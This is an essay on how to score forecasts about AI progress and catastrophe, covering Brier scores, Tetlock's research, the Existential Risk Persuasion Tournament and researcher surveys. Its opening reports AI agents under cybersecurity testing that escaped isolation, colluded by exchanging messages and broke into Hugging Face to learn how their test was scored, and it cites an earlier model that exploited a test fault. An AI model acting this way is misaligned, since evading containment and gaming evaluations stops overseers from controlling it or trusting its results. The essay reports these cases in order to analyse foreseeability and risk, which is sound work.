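In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

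A harm can be foreseeable without being likely. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This legal version of the cost-loss rule can make a company responsible for an event that it reasonably expected not to happen.

There is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of event. In 2024 it reported that one of its models had exploited a fault in the setup of a security test to get the answer in an unintended way. The *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI systems evading oversight five months before the break-in. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as of 21 July, and the company has since extended that monitoring.

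The 2024 incident, however, involved one model and stayed within OpenAI's own systems. Predicting that hundreds of agents would cooperate against another company is much harder. People also tend to overrate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of the participants thought a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Among other participants, who were told that the city had not paid and the flood had come, more than half judged the city negligent.

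Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face from one agent as well as from 700, so the scale of the attack matters less than it seems. It is harder to say what probability a careful person would have given a break-in beforehand. If, to use invented figures, better isolation would have cost $1 million and a break-in would do $50 million of damage, OpenAI should have paid for the isolation if the chance of a break-in was above 2%. The court could use real figures if OpenAI's staff wrote down, before the test began, how likely they thought an escape was and what it would cost to prevent.

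## How to score a community's forecasting record

If OpenAI's staff had written down the chance of an escape before the July test, anyone could now score their forecast. But one score would show little about their judgement. To decide which experts to believe about AI, people need scores for many forecasts, and for whole communities of experts as well as individuals.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one group gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 9%, they score 0.0004 and 0.0081 if it doesn't happen, and 0.9604 and 0.8281 if it does.

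| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96 | (1 − 0.09)² = 0.83 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.09² = 0.0081 |

A forecaster's record is her average score over all her forecasts. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives averages from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

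The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, so she does best by saying what she believes, at least when her forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The last term also makes scores on different questions hard to compare. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance, so a group that forecasts only rare disasters will have a good average in most years even if it has no skill. A comparison of two groups should use only questions that both have answered.

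### Rare disasters and extinction

When a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 9%, by 0.0077. When one does happen, the 9% forecast scores better by 0.13, which outweighs 17 outcomes without a disaster. Until the first disaster, the group with the lower forecasts has the better score every year, even if its forecasts are much too low.

Imagine an observer who trusts both groups equally. After ten separate dangers have passed without harm, her trust in the lower forecasts should have risen only to

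0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 0.91¹⁰) = 68%.

Reaching 95% would take 40 independent dangers that all passed without a catastrophe. No community has 40 independent chances of nuclear war or an AI catastrophe to learn from.

The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% score 0.98 and 0.9998, although the first is a hundred times higher. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It separates the two forecasts better, at 4.6 and 9.2, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong.

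Neither score helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. People scoring them in 2100 would give 0.0001 to a forecast of 1%, 0.0036 to a forecast of 6%, and the best possible score, 0, to a forecast of 0%, even if humanity had survived by luck.

### Experts on politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known study of experts' forecasts in the 1980s, after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

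The experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than well-informed outsiders. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts did worse than lesser-known ones.

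Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. From 2011 he and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies paid for. They called the top 2% superforecasters. Most of these people stayed accurate in later years, so luck can't explain their scores. But most of the tournament's questions were resolved within a year or so, while forecasts about AI often cover decades.

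Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can evidently help over decades in some subjects, but nobody yet knows whether AI is one of them.

### Climate models and the emissions they assumed

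Climate scientists have one of the best long forecasting records. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error.

Hausfather and colleagues then corrected for emissions. A climate projection combines a forecast of how much greenhouse gas people will release with a forecast of how the climate will respond, and climate modellers are experts only on the response. So they divided the warming in each projection by the extra heating it assumed, measured in watts per square metre, and did the same for the real world. Suppose a model projected 1.0 °C of warming from 2.0 watts of extra heating, and the world then warmed by 0.7 °C from 1.4 watts. The projected warming was more than 40% too high because the modellers misjudged emissions, but they were right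 about the climate's response, since the model and the world both warmed by 0.5 °C per watt.

With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The most famous, by James Hansen of NASA in 1988, overestimated the rate of warming by about 50% in its middle scenario. Most of the error came from overestimating future emissions of methane and of CFCs, which governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol.

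The same correction suits any forecast whose outcome depends on policy, because it doesn't penalise forecasters when people change course. Epidemiologists could correct for the number of contacts per person, and AI forecasters for the computing power that companies used. The forecaster has to name the quantity in advance, and someone else has to measure it. For AI catastrophe, the obvious quantity would be the strength of the safeguards, which nobody can yet measure as physicists measure watts.

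### Old predictions about AI

Early AI forecasts were mostly overconfident. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later found a mistake in the charts behind that comparison, so that finding deserves less weight than people have given it.

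In a 2016 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that experts were most optimistic about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, and that few discussed it as a medium-term prospect afterwards. This contradicts the popular story that experts have always thought human-level AI was twenty years away. The excitement of the 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The failed early forecasts therefore came from a small group over less than two decades, and most of today's forecasters were not part of it.

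*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes an old forecast that was exactly right. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year. Simon and Newell had no such trend to extend. Russell and Norvig may have been partly lucky to get the exact year, but trend lines also did well in Tetlock's study.

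### What AI researchers told successive surveys

Grace has led surveys of AI researchers since 2016 on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and the 2022 respondents gave the same chance by 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

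The thirteen-year shift is less reliable than it looks. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average. When they asked about every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the 2023 date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet their answers were about 70 years apart, five times the size of the shift. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

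A more specific forecast can already be checked. In 2023 the respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median in a further survey in December 2024 was about 2054. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026.

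A median 28 years too late is clearly a bad miss, but we can't calculate a Brier score from it without knowing how much probability the researchers gave to the next two years. Grace and colleagues could work that out from the three pairs of dates and probabilities that each respondent supplies. Todd did state a probability, giving AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Alexander reports that, as late as the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of doing so that year, which scores 0.90.

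### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tested whether experts and superforecasters could settle their differences about the largest dangers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They gave probabilities for disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes, and made dozens of shorter-term forecasts.

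*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the stages of the forecasting exercise. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw what other teams had written and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

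| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humans go extinct | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens 140 times as high as the risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. If the experts' figures are right, speeding up science could do more harm than good by the standards of someone who puts a high value on the distant future.

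### Why the argument changed so few minds

Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, hardly changed either group's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to get an embarrassing score. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when their forecasts would be scored.

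That explanation fits, but it applies to both sides, because a superforecaster who says 0.38% for 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment. The format may also be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled slow written exchanges, and one had often waited more than a week for a reply and forgotten the question by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so some superforecasters had few experts left to argue with.

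The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Such estimates can be unstable, too. In a side survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, after seeing different examples. An employee of the institute thought these differences would affect participants less, because most had considered the subject before. That is likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would turn 3% into 0.004%.

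The organisers knew they could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. So the tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate is therefore likely to overestimate other people's forecasts and lose points, whether or not the danger is real.

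### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
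|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad alone, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95. The experts had given the outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so an observer who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now give the experts' view a weight of 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 79%. Multiplying all four results together would raise that weight to more than 98%, but this would be a mistake because they are closer to one surprise than to four. They share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than either group expected.

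The olympiad question also entered the record early because AI succeeded. If it had failed, the question would still be open. Before a question's deadline, only forecasters who doubted the event can be proved wrong, so a tally taken then is biased against them. A fair tally would count only questions whose deadline has passed. The three test scores meet this standard, and they support the same conclusion.

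Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

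Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Tetlock found something similar in 2005. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't occur, whereas a rule of no change would miss every catastrophe.

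### The newer panel

The institute's standing panel of AI experts, which Murphy and colleagues described, answers questions with much earlier deadlines. In spring 2026 the institute asked what METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

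The forecasters seem to have relied on an outdated trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December takes about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which was the trend up to about 2024. With the recent trend of a doubling every four months, the forecast would have been more than 6 hours. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6 hours in 2025 and still seems to be on track. He was much too cautious about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. He expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had solved 94% by September.

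Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did. If human-level AI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In 2022, the superforecasters were the more sceptical group.

A careless question can make a forecasting score invalid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panel's report once described a figure as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what share of panel members would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. Someone who is 60% sure of rapid progress, and expects nearly everyone to recognise it if it comes, may answer 60%. Someone who is certain that the panel will split 60 to 40 would give the same answer, but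 the two forecasters should get very different scores in 2030.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

People who worry about AI and those who are sceptical both like to list the other side's failed forecasts. A fair comparison should count forecasts from either side only if they named an event, a date and a number, and should include misses that understated the danger as well as those that overstated it.

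By this rule, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, and the AI experts in the tournament and on the panel underestimated it less. Todd also underestimated it, as did the researchers in the 2024 survey, at least on mathematics. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

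The heads of AI companies erred the other way. Todd considers them only a little too optimistic, and says that what they predicted for six months' time usually took six to eighteen months. That assessment is generous, because several of the superforecasters' misses would also disappear if they were allowed three times the stated period. *AI 2027* was also too fast, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace, but it was closer than most forecasts.

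Forecasts of harm are harder to score because so few have included a number and a date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a useful test of whether worry leads people to exaggerate, because three-quarters of its 421 forecasters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of causing outcomes as bad as human extinction.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
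|---|---|---|
| Share of FrontierMath problems that AI solves | 40% | 40.7% |
| Share of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, that AI solves | 62% | 82% |
| Share of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, that AI solves | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
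| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These worried forecasters did not exaggerate AI's abilities overall, and they underestimated how soon it would help people without expert training make dangerous weapons. They overestimated public alarm, especially the few who expected job losses to push it above 5%. Epoch AI also cites a study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biology. But a dangerous ability may not have hurt anyone yet, and nobody in the survey forecast how many people would be hurt.

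Other warnings did overshoot. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. In 2021 hospitals still needed radiologists. If "completely obvious" means 95%, he scored 0.90, about the same as the forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's January 2024 report ranked misinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years, when many countries were due to hold elections. The Alan Turing Institute later found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the results of the elections it studied. The experts probably ranked misinformation too high, but their ranking can't be scored because it didn't specify an event or a probability.

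No forecast of mass deaths from AI has come due. On that question neither the worried nor the sceptical have a record.

### From progress to catastrophe

There is a good argument for now trusting the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the probability that very powerful AI arrives in time, multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Someone who has badly underestimated progress has probably set the first probability too low.

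A follow-up to the tournament, with 22 people who disagreed about AI, suggests that speed matters a good deal. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was about 40% and the sceptics' was about 30%, so the sceptics evidently thought AI could be very dangerous, but not soon.

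The scores themselves give less support. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-term risk. Among Epoch AI's forecasters, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A person can expect AI to do very well on tests and still think tests are a poor guide to what it will do in the world. This is roughly the view held by Ege Erdil, whose dates for human-level AI are much later than those of the *AI 2027* forecasters.

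The lack of a correlation isn't strong evidence either. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the forecasters' scores on the whole set were so close that they can hardly have distinguished skill from luck. The institute would have a better test if it compared only forecasts about AI after the next large group of questions falls due in 2030.

The superforecasters' answers show how much a mistake about speed should matter. In a later survey, the organisers asked them to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, and their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to about 1%. The newer panel's experts similarly put the chance of catastrophe five times as high with fast AI progress as with slow. Someone who now trusts the experts about speed, but the superforecasters about everything else, should therefore put the risk of extinction at about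 1%. The remaining gap, from 1% to 3%, concerns what such AI would do and whether people could stop it, and none of the 38 resolved questions tested that.

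## How far the lessons carry over to AI

No AI catastrophe has happened, so people judging the experts' 3% estimate often turn to older warnings. Sceptics mention predicted famines that didn't happen, and people who worry about AI mention the ozone layer. Both arguments depend on how each side chose its cases and how much those cases have in common with AI.

### The warnings people remember

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics. His examples include famine, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse. In Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, the physicist Tony Rothman groups the year-2000 bug with the Mayan calendar and the fear that a particle collider would make a black hole and swallow the Earth.

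These lists mix expert forecasts with fears that experts didn't share. Physicists said the collider was safe, and epidemiologists didn't predict zombies. The lists also leave out warnings that came true, probably because people remember the disaster and forget the warning. For years before Katrina, engineers and journalists warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans. One of Lewis's examples was also closer to the truth than he allows. He quotes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions and answers that COVID-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

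On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes fun of a cruder version of the argument from failed warnings, in which people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. Ten failed warnings are better evidence than one about coffee, but weaker than they look. Even if one expert warning in four came true, ten in a row would fail 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

Nobody could ever compile a list that included a correct warning of human extinction. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the resulting bias with a toy model. Let P be the probability that some past catastrophe would occur, and Q the probability that humans would survive it. Someone is left to study the past if there was no catastrophe (probability 1 − P) or if people survived one (probability PQ). Among those histories, the share that contains the catastrophe is

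PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 10% and Q is 20%, this is 0.02 / 0.92 = 2.2%. Survivors who estimated the danger from their own past would put it at less than a quarter of its true size. If Q were zero, their past would show no sign of the danger, however large it was.

The bias is small for disasters that most people survive. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of humanity, but many survivors were able to record it. Some philosophers think that survival is evidence even about the risk of extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think the marksmen meant to miss.

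Researchers can get round this problem for cosmic dangers. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that if such events often destroyed planets, most observers would live early in the universe's history, on planets that formed before the Earth. The Earth formed fairly late, so these events must be rare, at most about one in a billion years. We have no such evidence about machines that people have only just begun to build. For AI it hardly matters whether Leslie is right, because no earlier system could have killed everyone, so worried people and sceptics alike would have expected humanity to survive this long.

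The claim that past warnings prevented disasters has a similar weakness. Suppose 100 planets each faced a danger that would kill everyone unless people heeded a warning, and people heeded it on only 30. Historians on those 30 planets would find that warnings had always worked, because no one on the other 70 would have survived to report otherwise. People who make this claim often cite the ozone treaty, where measurements support it, but seldom mention the small firms that ignored the year-2000 bug and came to little harm.

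History therefore can't show how likely a warning about AI is to be right. It is a better guide to how experts should state, revise and check such warnings, if AI is similar enough to past cases for the same methods to work.

### AI beside the earlier hazards

| | Asteroids | Ozone | Year-2000 bug | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on the mechanism? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does evidence arrive steadily? | Yes | Mostly | From tests | On abilities, but much less on danger |
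| Can independent groups see the data? | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |
| Who gains? | Hardly anyone | CFC makers, from denial | Suppliers, from alarm | Developers, from either |
| Can people correct an error afterwards? | Not after a large impact | Over decades | Usually within days | Not after extinction |

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate with many bold, unsupported claims. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy argues that AI could become dangerous in countless ways, including by someone's deliberate design, so ruling out one of them proves little. He is right, but this also makes the warning harder to test. Chemists could measure the reactions that destroy ozone, and a different result would have refuted the theory. No single experiment could refute the warning about AI, though researchers can test particular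 steps in the argument, such as whether agents evade oversight.

Evidence about what AI can do arrives every few weeks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that progress will be continuous but very steep. Steady evidence helps only if people can act on it in time. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems that can handle tasks 64 times as long as when it was proposed.

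Outsiders often can't check the evidence at all. In May 2026 Google announced that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2026) that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google hadn't published the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied existing software. Companies can use such secrecy to exaggerate an ability as easily as to hide a danger, so it hampers both alarmists and sceptics.

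Motives in the AI debate are just as mixed. Yampolskiy compares AI developers who deny the risk to tobacco companies, because the developers' salaries and shares depend on unrestricted development. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the opposite accusation from the AI investor Marc Andreessen, that some chief executives warn of danger because they would profit from rules that shut out competitors. Lewis thinks companies also warn of danger to get attention.

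A speaker's motive affects how much anyone can learn from a warning, even though it doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a company would call its product dangerously powerful 80% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought the danger was 50% likely before hearing the warning should raise that only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%. A warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. If an expert would leave a good job to speak out 20% of the time when the danger is real, and 4% of the time when it isn't because some experts are sincere but wrong, the same calculation gives 83%.

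The last difference, whether people can correct a mistake, matters most for policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict limits on what companies may release. They argue that such limits burden people who have done no harm and would keep failing because AI needs no scarce material like enriched uranium. They would rather spread defences across society, so that no single failure is fatal.

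The AI Futures Project objects that this can't work if the defenders' own AI systems turn against them. Time may also be short. Yampolskiy likens the fastest scenario to global warming of 100 degrees in a week, which would leave no time to fix problems after they appear, the way many firms handled the Y2K bug in 2000. Governments can repeal an unnecessary restriction, as they did with recombinant DNA, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This favours restrictions with an end date over waiting, at least for the most capable systems.

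### Can a probability of AI catastrophe guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case against relying on such numbers in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

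Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

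Those numbers are so large because few of the imagined questions concern rare events. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events, the chance that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that result would already count against a forecaster. But nobody has 300 questions about events that resemble the end of humanity.

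They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. This is plausible, but a forecaster can also arrive at a high estimate by correctly averaging over uncertainty. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should say about 5%, which is five hundred times the lower figure.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that even an accurate guess about the risk would not be enough to justify restrictions, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. It favors policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and it opposes limits on AI development on the grounds that they would increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that limits would increase it.

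Hickman (2024) adds in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one than a number. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks numbers help people see why they disagree. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. The inconsistency rather supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have noticed it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

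In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor extended their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because the true risk might be zero, and contrasted it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answered that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also noted that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. That example is hand-picked, but it shows that great uncertainty about a risk is no reason to act as if the risk were zero.

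As with any precaution, the disagreement matters only if the threshold for acting lies between the rival estimates. A rule requiring companies to report AI incidents might be worth having if the risk is above 0.01%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% both exceed that, and the AI Futures Project and its opponents both support such a rule. The threshold for a ban on training larger models is perhaps 2%, so the case for it depends on which group is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor are correct that the evidence can't settle that. But a minister who rejects the ban is still betting that the risk is below 2%.

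### Do forecasts make AI seem inevitable?

Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of advanced AI can also be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think it is inevitable will race to build it. They trace today's confidence about AI to old beliefs about history. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that superhuman intelligence was certain to come, though he couldn't say how. Ten years later he added that people would do anything to build it first.

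A forecaster who says that AI will automate research by 2028 if nobody slows it down has not shown that slowing it is impossible, so the forecast does not justify the word "inevitable". Readers who overlook the "if" may give up on a choice they still have.

Their case against the forecasts themselves is weaker. They say anyone who expects advanced AI soon must show that technology will keep improving exponentially, but progress only has to last until AI becomes dangerous and could then level off. They concede that forecasts based on the curve sceptics prefer, which flattens out, have failed too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis used such a curve to predict that internet use would settle at about 72%, and in the United States it has reached about 92%. They also cite economists who found that research was becoming less productive. Since then METR has estimated, without relying on any philosophy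 of history, that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled.

### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often say that people who warn about AI have cried wolf, because companies keep releasing new models without a catastrophe. Defenders answer that almost nobody predicted a catastrophe from a particular model, or by a date that has passed. The 2023 statement on extinction gave no date. An open letter in March 2023 asked companies to pause the training of the largest models for six months, but did not predict a disaster if they refused. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.

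This answers the literal charge, but it is little evidence that the warnings are right, since a group that never names a date can have no failed predictions. Grace defends people whose warnings go unfulfilled, but she admits on worldspiritsockpuppet that such leniency could excuse any number of false alarms. To prevent that, she proposes scoring the whole record of a person or a movement.

Some advocates also set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, a level that Meta's freely downloadable Llama 2 had already passed. Models of that size have caused no catastrophe. The proposal was a precaution, not a prediction, but people who hear "this could be an existential risk" may understandably miss the difference.

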